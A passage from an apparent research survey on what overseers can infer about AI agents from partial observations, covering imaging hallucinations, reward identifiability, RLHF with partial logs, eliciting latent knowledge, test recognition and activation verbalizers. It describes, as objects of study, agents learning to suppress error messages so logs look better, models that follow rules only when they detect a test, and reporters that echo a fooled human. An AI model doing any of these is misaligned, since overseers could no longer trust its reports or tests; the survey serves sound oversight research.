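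More logs lower Fano's bound on the helper's error rate, but a low bound can again mislead. Scarlett and Cevher show that if several logs are independent given the cause, together they contain at most the sum of the information in each. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 2.6 bits, so it requires at least three one-bit logs. If three logs each halve the list of suspects, cutting it from sixteen to two, the bound falls to zero, but the helper is still wrong half the time.

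This form of the inequality is no use for yes-or-no questions, because with M = 2 the right-hand side is −I(Q; R), which is never positive. For a question such as whether the agent asked permission, one has to calculate the error directly, as above.

### The part of an image that the prior supplies

In imaging, it is possible to separate what the data fix from what the prior adds. Take a picture with two pixels and an instrument that records only their sum. If the reading is 10, the picture could be (5, 5), (8, 2) or any other pair with that sum. Suppose a program returns (8, 2). Its answer splits into two parts:

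(8, 2) = (5, 5) + (3, −3).

The reading determines only the (5, 5) part of the program's answer, (8, 2). The remaining part, (3, −3), sums to zero, so it lies in the null space and must have come from the program's prior. If the true picture is (2, 8), the answer is badly wrong but still matches the reading exactly.

The same split works for any linear instrument. Let the data be y = Ax plus noise, where x is the picture and A is a matrix. The pseudoinverse of A, written A⁺, turns data into the smallest picture that fits them. Any reconstruction x̂ is the sum of a measured part, A⁺Ax̂, and a null-space part, x̂ − A⁺Ax̂.

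Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use this split to map hallucinations, the false structures that a reconstruction method introduces. They treat patterns recorded so faintly that noise would swamp them as part of the null space. They find errors in the measured part by comparing it with A⁺y, which requires only the data. They find errors in the null-space part by subtracting the true null-space part, which requires the original object. Similarly, an overseer who has only a log can catch a helper contradicting the log, but cannot locate errors in what the helper adds beyond it.

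In their main test, Bhadra and colleagues simulated an MRI scanner that took a third of the usual measurements. They trained a neural network called a U-Net on 2,500 brain scans of adults and compared it with two methods that learn nothing from other scans. On 69 new adult scans, the U-Net produced visibly fewer null-space errors and recovered fine structures that the other methods smoothed away. On 69 scans of children with epilepsy, it added false structures and did about as badly as the others. These results suggest that a learned prior helps when the new case resembles the training data. However, the children's scans also came from different machines, so age may not explain all of the drop in performance.

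In one adult scan, all three methods showed the same false structure, which came from simulated measurement errors rather than a prior. The null-space maps therefore left it out. The plain A⁺y reconstruction has no null-space hallucinations by definition, but only because it leaves out everything the instrument did not measure.

### Why accuracy on familiar cases can cause false details

A reconstruction method can invent a detail in one case because it recovers that detail accurately in another. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear measurements in *The troublesome kernel*. Let x be a scan and d a detail, such as a small lesion, that changes the data by at most a tiny amount δ. Suppose that a method reconstructs x + d to within δ, and that any change to its input changes its output by at most L times as much. Then, given the data for x alone, plus any noise up to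 δ, the method returns x + d to within (1 + 2L)δ. The noisy data for x differ from the data for x + d by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and the method's original error adds at most δ.

To demonstrate this, Gottschling and colleagues added two drawings, a thumb and Mickey Mouse, to a brain scan and trained a network to reconstruct the altered scan from 20% of the usual measurements. They designed Mickey Mouse to lie in the null space, while the thumb left a clear trace in the data. When they gave the network the data from the plain scan, it drew in Mickey Mouse and correctly left out the thumb.

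The method in this theorem can be perfectly stable, but a method that avoids the error by getting both versions right is unstable. Suppose two images are a distance D apart, their data are only c apart, and a method reconstructs each image to within ε. Its outputs are then at least D − 2ε apart, so it magnifies the difference in the data by a factor of at least (D − 2ε)/c. With D = 10, ε = 1 and c = 0.01, that factor is 800. A little noise can then switch the output from one image to the other, and Gottschling and colleagues prove that random noise does this with nonzero probability.

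Priors can still be useful. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that, given correct information about which images are possible, some networks achieve small errors on all of them and don't hallucinate. The harm comes from a prior that is wrong for the case, or from training a method to be more accurate than its data allow.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends the result about transferred details to nonlinear measurements with additive noise. That still doesn't cover a written log, but a helper could make a similar mistake. If it learned from one incident that an agent edited a file without permission, it might wrongly report the same about another agent whose log looks identical.

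### Why realistic output isn't evidence of truth

An account can read like a real one and still be inaccurate. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) distinguishes two qualities of a restored image. *Distortion* is the average difference between the restored image and the original. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the restored images as a group resemble real ones, and it is perfect when even the best possible judge can only guess which are which. It doesn't depend on whether a restored image matches its original, so a program that ignored its input and returned a random photograph would have perfect perceptual quality.

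Blau and Michaeli proved that when the data leave the original uncertain, there is a limit on how well any method can do on both distortion and perceptual quality. Near that limit, a method can reduce distortion only by giving up perceptual quality, and vice versa, whatever measure of distortion is used. For example, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of all the originals that fit the data, weighted by their probability, and an average of sharp images is blurry. A method far from the limit can improve both, so a sharp image isn't evidence of error.

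*Posterior sampling* avoids the blur by picking one of the originals that fit the data at random, according to its probability, instead of averaging them. The results are perfectly realistic, and their mean squared error is exactly twice the minimum. The error doubles because the true original and the sampled one are independent draws from the same distribution, and the squared difference between two such draws averages twice the variance.

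The permission example shows that realistic reports can be less accurate than unrealistic ones. Suppose a helper with the uninformative log reports "didn't ask" for a random 10% of edits, to match the known rate. Over 1,000 edits it reports about 100 breaches, the right number, but only about 10 of them are real, and it misses the other 90 or so actual breaches. Its error rate is 18%, against 10% for the helper that always answers "asked". An overseer who checked the reports against past statistics would find nothing wrong.

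Perfect realism doesn't always cost a doubling of the error. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found that posterior sampling is often not optimal, and that other methods can be more accurate with no loss of perceptual quality. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates their formula for the smallest possible squared error. For perfectly realistic output it is

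D* + (P*)²,

where D* is the minimum squared error and P* measures how far the blurry averages are, as a group, from real images.

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that perfect perceptual quality entails at least twice the inherent uncertainty of the problem. But they use a stricter standard. Blau, Michaeli and Freirich require the restored images as a whole to match the distribution of real images, whereas Cohen and colleagues require the outputs for each set of data to have the same distribution as the originals that could have produced those data. Only posterior sampling meets this stricter standard perfectly.

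They also measure uncertainty differently, by the *entropy power* of the error, which describes how widely the errors spread. If h(X | Y) is the entropy of the original X given the data Y, and d is the number of dimensions, the inherent uncertainty is

N(X | Y) = e^(2h(X | Y)/d) / (2πe).

No method can get below N(X | Y). As the outputs become more realistic, this lower bound rises to 2N(X | Y), more steeply in higher dimensions. If the original is Gaussian, perfect realism exactly doubles the minimum.

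Cohen and colleagues then compared many methods for enlarging photographs fourfold, along with diffusion models (a type of image generator) that fill in missing regions. No method combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. Entropy is hard to estimate for images, so they used an upper bound on the uncertainty, which makes the experiments less exact than the theorem. They tested only images but suggest extending the work to audio, video and text.

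Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial AI method for speeding up MRI scans, that suggests how this can matter in hospitals. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% of them contained new artifacts. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Doctors could rule that out because other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

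### Faces that software made up

The face upsampler *PULSE* (2020) illustrates the null space in photographs. Given a tiny picture of a face, it searches the output of a face generator for a sharp face that shrinks to the same picture. If a face 1,024 pixels wide has to match an input 16 pixels wide, each input pixel fixes little more than the average colour of a block of 4,096 pixels, and the generator supplies the rest. In June 2020, people who gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama got back the face of a white man. That face passed the program's test because it shrank to roughly the right picture.

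A mask hides even more than pixelation does. On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) fatally shot Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Pictures of the agent without his mask soon appeared on social media. Lead Stories (2026) found that Grok, an AI tool, had made them from screenshots of a video in which he wore one. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the image circulated with a name, and at least two men with that name who had no connection to the shooting received angry messages. One owned a gun shop in Missouri, and Brumfiel (2026) reported that the other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

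PolitiFact (2026) noted that the gun-shop owner happened to resemble the generated face. The likeness would have seemed to confirm the name to anyone who took the picture for a photograph, although it carried no information about who was behind the mask. NPR couldn't establish where the name came from, so the picture may have supported a false identification without starting it. News organisations identified a different man as the agent. PolitiFact describes evidence unrelated to his face, in which details that Vice President Vance gave about an earlier incident matched a court filing that named the officer.

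Viewers can spot the errors in some AI-enhanced pictures. Later that month, Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) examined an enhanced still from a real video of another shooting, in which an agent's head and hands were missing and a leg had merged with a gun. Viewers know enough about bodies to notice such errors, but when AI replaces a mask with a plausible face, they can't tell from the picture whether the face is accurate.

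### Measuring hallucination

Common measures of image quality are poor at finding invented details. *Hallucination Score* (2025) shows enlarged images in which people could see hallucinations that four standard measures often missed. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) reports the same problem for CT and MRI scans, where several common measures did not consistently separate hallucinated regions from sound ones. It proposes a method that examines an image patch by patch. The method was tuned on known kinds of hallucination, but in MRI scans it also detected kinds it hadn't been tuned for, such as the removal of a dark spot.

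Testing a measure of hallucination requires labelled examples. *HalluGen* (2025) describes this as a circular problem, since labelling takes experts, who often disagree. It therefore generates realistic hallucinations of chosen kinds, so that the labels are known from the start. In *VHA* (2026), 200 participants instead rated 540 images from six enlargement methods for hallucination on a five-point scale while viewing the originals. The best-known earlier approach, prompting a model for a hallucination score, had a correlation of 0.54 with their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. VQ-R1, another existing measure, correlated at 0.18.

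The raters needed the originals, which an investigator with a real case doesn't have. Iagaru and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need them. From a collection of possible images, they select all those that could have produced the observed data, allowing for noise, and measure the distance D between the two that differ most. Any single answer could be wrong by at least D/2. They also prove that a method that returns only realistic images that fit the data can't add a false detail larger than the greatest D for any data. They tested their approach on handwritten digits, MRI scans and satellite images.

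The calculation measures ambiguity without anyone having to know the truth, and an overseer would want the same for an agent's log. But it requires an exact description of how the data are produced and a collection that represents everything the truth might be. Imaging laboratories can often provide both. For logs, someone would first have to run agents through many episodes with known histories and find out which of them produce the same log.

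## When a model's goals and behaviour are identifiable from partial observation

Overseers often want to know an agent's goals as well as what it did, because its goals would help them predict its behaviour in untested situations. Several theorems establish when an observer can infer goals from behaviour or from people's feedback. Unlike the imaging results, these theorems are directly about agents, although most apply to small, idealised worlds with a finite number of states.

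### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers usually represent an agent's goals by a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. In symbols,

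π = p(R),

where π is the policy, p the planner and R the reward function. They suppose that an observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action, and ask whether the observer can also work out p and R.

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't identify its goals. For any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from that reward to that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. Suppose an agent deletes its logs every night. It may value free disk space and plan well. It may value nothing and delete logs out of habit, or it may want to keep them and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what it wants. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's full policy. The theorem comes from work on inferring human preferences, but it uses nothing specific to people.

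Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, although assuming that a scene has few sources was enough to single out the right explanation in the star example. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's behaviour alone has a million bits. Running any compatible planner on its reward function yields that behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter. A pair with no goal, in which the planner produces the behaviour directly, is barely longer, so it is among the simplest explanations. Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back adds only a few characters to the program. These results hold for any programming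 language that can express such basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that an explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that no amount of observation can supply the *normative assumptions* an observer needs, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many such assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about each other's motives. A helper that reports why an agent deleted its logs relies on assumptions of the same kind, which may suit an AI agent less well than a person.

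### Which differences between rewards matter

An overseer may not need the exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observable data, and the intended use as another function g. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂,

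f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This is the definition of identifiability again, with the reward function as the hidden record.

Some differences between reward functions can't be detected from an expert's demonstrations, even if the observer knows that the expert plans perfectly. One is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. For example, one reward function might give 10 for a finished report, while another gives 4 for a draft and 6 for finishing it, and subtracts 4 if the agent deletes the draft. Without discounting, every route to a finished report has a total reward of 10 under both. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so an overseer who only wants the best policy can ignore it.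 But the overseer can't learn from demonstrations whether the expert values drafts for their own sake.

Other differences between reward functions affect behaviour only outside the environment where the observer collected the data. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 5 for each outcome have the same average as rewards of 10 for X and 0 for Y, so a perfect planner acts identically under both. In a new environment where X happens 90% of the time, the averages are 5 and 9. If the planner could choose a guaranteed reward of 6 instead, it would do so under the first reward function but not the second.

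Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose a person sees the complete records of two runs, h₁ and h₂, and chooses the better one. Researchers often assume that the probability of choosing h₁ is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(h₁) − G(h₂)))),

where G is the *return*, the total reward over a run, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better run. With β = 1, a run whose return is 2 points higher wins about 88% of the time, so the frequency of each choice reveals the difference in return. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons determine every return, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant has no effect on which policy is best.

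### Feedback from a person who sees only a log

That theorem assumes that the person sees everything that happened. Lang and colleagues study *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) without this assumption. RLHF is a widely used way of training language models in which developers fit a return function to people's comparisons and then train the model to maximise it.

In their model, the person receives only a signal o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(h | o) about which run h produced it. The person then judges the log by its expected return,

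Σ_h B(h | o) · G(h).

A learner that doesn't account for the missing information treats the person's estimate of a run's return as the true return, so it trains the agent to produce runs that look good. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy looks better than an optimal policy and causes the person to overestimate its returns by more than they would the optimal policy's. In *overjustification*, the trained policy causes the person to underestimate its returns by less than they would an optimal policy's, but sacrifices some true return to do so. They prove that if each run always leaves the same log and the policy the learner rates highest isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that the learner rates lower.

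One of their examples shows how both failures arise. An agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package worth 10 points that needs the driver. A failed attempt loses 5 points. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. Suppose that a hidden failure loses 6 points and that CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the person thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

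| What happened | True return | Return the person expects from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

The last two runs leave the same log, so the person gives both the average of 1 and −5. An agent that tries to install CUDA and logs any errors has an average return of 3.5, which the person estimates correctly. An agent that hides its errors averages only 3, but the person estimates 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The person is already quite suspicious, but they would have to put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6 (about 83%) for honest logging to look better.

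More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the person is 90% sure that a log with only the driver conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, but the person estimates that return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging returns −2.5 on average, which the person estimates correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the full log shows the person that nothing is hidden. This behaviour is called overjustification, and here it lowers the average return by 3.5 points.

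A person who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would make neither mistake. If the agent always attempts the installation and hides failures, that person would infer from a log showing only the driver that the attempt failed. The mistakes happen when people's beliefs don't match what the agent has learned to do. Real people are also less consistent than the people in the model, and Lang and colleagues expect this to make the problem at least as bad in practice.

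### What a correct model of the person's beliefs can recover

Suppose the learner knows exactly what the person believes after seeing each log. It can then attribute the feedback to the runs the person had in mind. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, a return function G̃ fits the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

B is the matrix of the person's beliefs, and its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under those beliefs for every log. Γ is the operation that adds up rewards over a run, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function could produce. The *ambiguity* is the set of changes that belong to both ker B and im Γ. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return function G up to a constant c.

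The CUDA example has a larger ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the person considers these two histories equally likely, the learner could add 100 points to success with suppressed errors and subtract 100 from success with full logging without changing any comparison. A learner that happened to choose those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the person's beliefs.

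However, a learner can sometimes identify the goal even when a log is ambiguous. In another example, an agent installs Python and then perhaps NumPy. A successful NumPy install leaves no message, so a log that shows only Python could mean that the agent stopped there or that it also installed NumPy. The learner can work out the return for stopping from other logs, because those runs pass through the same states. It can then use the feedback on the ambiguous log to work out the return for installing NumPy without a message.

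Lang and colleagues tested both examples in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

### When the model of the person is imperfect

In practice, nobody has an exact model of what a person believes. Lang and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong one can still be useful, provided that the true beliefs leave no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a sufficiently small ρ, the inferred returns satisfy

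‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where the bars measure overall size and Q depends on how well the person's beliefs separate different return functions. Halving the error in the belief model halves this bound. But Q can be very large when the beliefs almost erase a difference, in much the same way that a lens almost erases the difference between two crowded groups of stars.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person judges a run by a few features, since people don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system. These features might include whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The return is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the feedback applies the same weights to the features the person believes are present.

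Suppose a reviewer gives 3 points to a valid block of code without noticing its vulnerability, and −2 to another valid block after noticing a similar vulnerability. A learner that knows what the reviewer noticed can subtract the first score from the second to find that a vulnerability is worth −5, then correct the first block's score from 3 to −2. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability, the feedback is compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. The reviewer can therefore miss a problem in some cases, but must notice each kind of problem at least occasionally unless the learner has other knowledge that determines its value.

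The learner doesn't always need the true belief model. Lang and Forré say that one belief model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the other allows. They prove that if a model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, the learner recovers the exact return function. A broader model is more likely to cover the true one but tends to leave more ambiguity. The theorem allows the model to be broader than necessary but not slightly wrong. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work.

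Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large AI model, using its internal representations as the features. To imitate what a person would miss, developers might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model might imitate a person's mistakes in its answers while its internal representations still encode what the person would miss. The covering model would then be wrong about exactly the features that the person overlooks.

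### Two reporters with the same training score

The target model's internal state may contain information that a log leaves out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021), describes the problem of extracting this information. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the view would look normal, but the system's internal state might still contain the information that the diamond was gone. Developers could train a *reporter* to read this state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

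To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they already know. If they label these examples correctly, two different kinds of reporter would get perfect scores. A *direct translator* reports what the system's internal state implies about the vault, while a *human simulator* works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. The two disagree when the camera footage misleads the person, which is when an overseer most needs the reporter to be right.

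This problem differs from that of a log that omits a request for permission, because the system's activations might completely determine whether the diamond is there. A good enough helper could then read the answer off them. But the training data don't determine which of the two reporters the developers get.

Developers could try to distinguish the translator from the simulator with examples where appearances mislead but they know the truth. For instance, they might replace the diamond with a picture and train the reporter to answer that the diamond is gone. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then score lower than the translator. But a reporter could simulate the developers, who know about the swap. It would still miss any theft too sophisticated for them to stage or detect.

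Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered rewarding simpler or faster reporters. The system already represents where the diamond is, so reporting it may take less work than simulating a person. This approach works only if the system's concepts are close enough to human ones, because translating very different concepts could be harder than predicting what a person would say. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to reporters directly, but it is another reason to doubt that the simplest explanation of the data is the one people want.

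Checking a reporter's answers for consistency has a similar weakness. If the answers include both that the diamond is there and that someone has stolen it, at least one is wrong. But a person who has been fooled can have perfectly consistent beliefs, so a reporter that simulates that person can give answers that are consistent and false.

Some evidence suggests that models contain usable knowledge of this kind. Lang and Forré describe studies in which a linear probe on a model's activations could sometimes predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's own output was false. They note that other researchers interpret such findings differently. An overseer would have difficulty showing that a probe will keep tracking the truth when people are wrong, because human labels can't test that. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described eliciting latent knowledge as an unsolved problem.

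### Tests that a model can recognise

Overseers also test models by watching what they do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, argues that if a model can pick up clues that it is being tested, as some current models can, such tests can't verify that it is aligned.

The argument treats alignment as a hidden hypothesis that determines how the model acts in every situation, while a test covers only a finite set of interactions. Suppose two hypotheses produce the same behaviour throughout the test, whatever the model can observe there about being tested, but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, one model might follow the safety rules everywhere, and the other only when it detects signs of a test. Each possible test result then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no method of scoring the results can distinguish them.

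The proof is correct, but it assumes most of its conclusion, namely that some misaligned hypothesis matches the aligned one throughout the test. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that this won't hold for every way of describing alignment. The paper also lists test recognition among the assumptions the result depends on, but the proof never uses it. A model that can't recognise tests could still behave well in every tested situation and badly in an untested one.

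Test recognition undermines random sampling. Suppose overseers draw 3,000 test cases at random from a model's real use and find no violations. If the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, they can be 95% confident, without knowing its goals, that it commits violations in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases. But if the model recognises the tests, the result may apply only to its behaviour under test, even though the prompts came from real use.

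Identifiability can return if one of the assumptions fails, although Santos-Grueiro does not settle when this would be enough. Overseers could make tests indistinguishable from real use, or check a random sample of it. Either method would again let them estimate how often violations occur, provided they can recognise a violation. Neither would rule out very rare violations, because a model that misbehaves once in a million cases has about a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 tests.

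Developers could also show that some hypotheses are impossible. If they established that a model's behaviour depends only on features that the tests cover thoroughly, they could rule out different behaviour elsewhere. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same test behaviour. Santos-Grueiro points out that overseers would then need to know which internal patterns indicate alignment rather than just competence or a habit of refusing certain requests.

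Ordinary testing can still establish a lot despite the theorem. A single violation shows that a model doesn't always follow a rule, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly rejects the conclusion that behavioural tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception. Passing a test rules out every hypothesis under which the model would have failed it. The remaining hypotheses may differ on the model's goals but still match on many things that an overseer wants to know.

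### Coarser questions and bounds

A signal that isn't enough to answer a detailed question may still be enough to answer a coarser one. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for noisy signals: a question is identifiable exactly when every pair of hidden states with different answers produces different probability distributions over signals. Merging answers leaves fewer pairs to distinguish, so it can never make the question harder. For example, the log that split the 16 suspect processes into two groups determines the culprit's group but not the culprit. Similarly, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could estimate what share of the message-board activity they had without knowing what the missing messages contained.

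This condition is weaker than requiring a certain answer from a single signal. For two equally likely states, Jiao and colleagues show that the lowest possible error rate is

(1 − TV) / 2,

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of signals. Consider the log that records requests for permission but loses one in five. It shows a request 80% of the time if the agent asked and never if it didn't, so TV is 0.8. If asking and not asking were equally likely, the best helper would be wrong 10% of the time. A second log of the same kind, with independent losses, would raise TV to 0.96 and reduce the error to 2%.

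Repeating a measurement doesn't help distinguish two states if the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions of results is zero, as it is for a log that never records requests. Jiao and colleagues prove this for any number of independent repetitions, but note that a different measurement might still distinguish the states. For example, a request missing from the log might appear in a record kept by the person who would have received it.

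The theorems are general, so they apply to AI oversight wherever someone can state how probable each signal is under each hidden state. Stating these probabilities is realistic for a log with a known rate of loss, but much harder for a summary written by another AI model.

Even when an answer isn't identifiable, an overseer may be able to bound it. In the CUDA example, comparisons can't determine separate returns for success with and without suppressed errors. But if the person considers the two equally likely, comparisons do determine their average, which is 15 points above the return for an open failure. If the overseer also knows that no run is worth more than 17 points above an open failure, each kind of success must be worth between 13 and 17 points above it. As long as the 17-point limit is correct, the overseer can be sure that the person prefers either kind of success to an open failure,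 but still doesn't know which kind the person prefers.

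## Experiments on tools that explain a model's internal activations

Verbalizers now answer questions about a model's internal state. In 2021 a reporter that could do this was still a thought experiment. Experimenters can plant a fact in a target model and check whether the verbalizer finds it, which investigators of a real incident can't do. The results depend heavily on whether the verbalizer could have got the answer from a source other than the activation.

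### How verbalizers work

A *forward pass* is one run of an input through a model's layers. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a family of methods that copy an activation from the target model's forward pass into a forward pass of a second model, often a copy of the first. The second model continues a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and its continuation serves as a description of the activation. *SelfIE* (2024) uses a similar technique to have a model explain its own activations. Neither method needs training if the two models are the same.

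LatentQA trains the verbalizer to explain activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, LatentQA's developers had another AI model write prompts designed to produce a known attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about the prompts. They gave the prompts to the target model, recorded its activations, and trained the verbalizer to answer the questions from those activations.

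Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their *activation oracles* learn to answer questions about the target model's instructions, to classify texts, and to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The oracle receives a question in plain English along with some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target model's activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, rescaled to the same length:

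h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle's answer therefore depends on the signal v, on the question and on the oracle's own prior.

### High scores without any activations

An overseer usually has the target model's input, so a verbalizer is most useful if it adds information beyond that input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define *privileged* information as what can be learned about a model only by looking inside it. They began with a test that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers, in which the target model reads a phrase about, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations.

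Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the phrase and the question, but no activations. On Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, this text-only baseline averaged 0.64 over six kinds of question. The LatentQA verbalizer also averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, another model of that size, the baseline scored 0.68 and the LatentQA verbalizer scored 0.61.

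The verbalizer must have gotten some information from the activations, because it never saw the phrase. But its score is not evidence that it found anything in them beyond the phrase, because anyone who knows the phrase is about the United States can name the dollar from general knowledge.

A second experiment showed that verbalizers could get similar scores by rebuilding the text from its activations, though it didn't prove that they work this way. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text this way, which researchers call *text inversion*. Given the activations of every token at one layer, the model recovered the text almost word for word. An ordinary model that answered the questions from the rebuilt text also averaged 0.64, doing worse than the verbalizer on two kinds of question about athletes and better on one about food.

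Text rebuilt from just one token's activation kept the original's general shape but included false details. A release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003, and a team's 2005 move into Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium. A reader without the original would have no reason to doubt either false detail.

### Made-up people

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of biographies of fictional people, to separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Each person has six attributes, including a country of origin and a favourite food. The researchers trained the target model on the biographies but did not show them to the verbalizer. In one version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often each method named the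 right country on Llama 3.

| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit stereotypes | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the verbalizer had been reading the target model's knowledge, shuffling the attributes should have made little difference, since the target model learned the shuffled facts too. Instead its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.03. Its answers also matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target model had actually learned. The 0.72 was therefore mostly a measure of how well one can guess a person's country from their name. (The text-only baseline could have guessed the same way, but it tended to give long answers, and the researchers counted only the first 20 tokens.)

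In the last experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the roles by training the verbalizer, but not the target model, on a set of invented facts. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, because the target's activations did not contain the facts. The LatentQA verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and averaged 0.27. When the target model was also trained on the facts, the average was 0.24, so that training made no visible difference to the score. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in these two tests, and some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But the verbalizer could limit its guesses to those values only because it had learned them in training, so those answers also came from the verbalizer rather than from the target's activations.

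The low scores on shuffled and invented facts are weaker evidence than this reversal. Missing a fact counts against a verbalizer only if the activations contain that fact in a readable form. A linear probe that Li and colleagues trained to read the invented facts from the activations averaged only about 0.25, with at most ten options to choose from. The invented answers were also new to the verbalizer, which would lower the score of even a verbalizer that reads activations well.

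All of these experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions, and larger models may behave differently. The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. The method's average on the first test rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same evaluation one job at a time instead of in parallel.

### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

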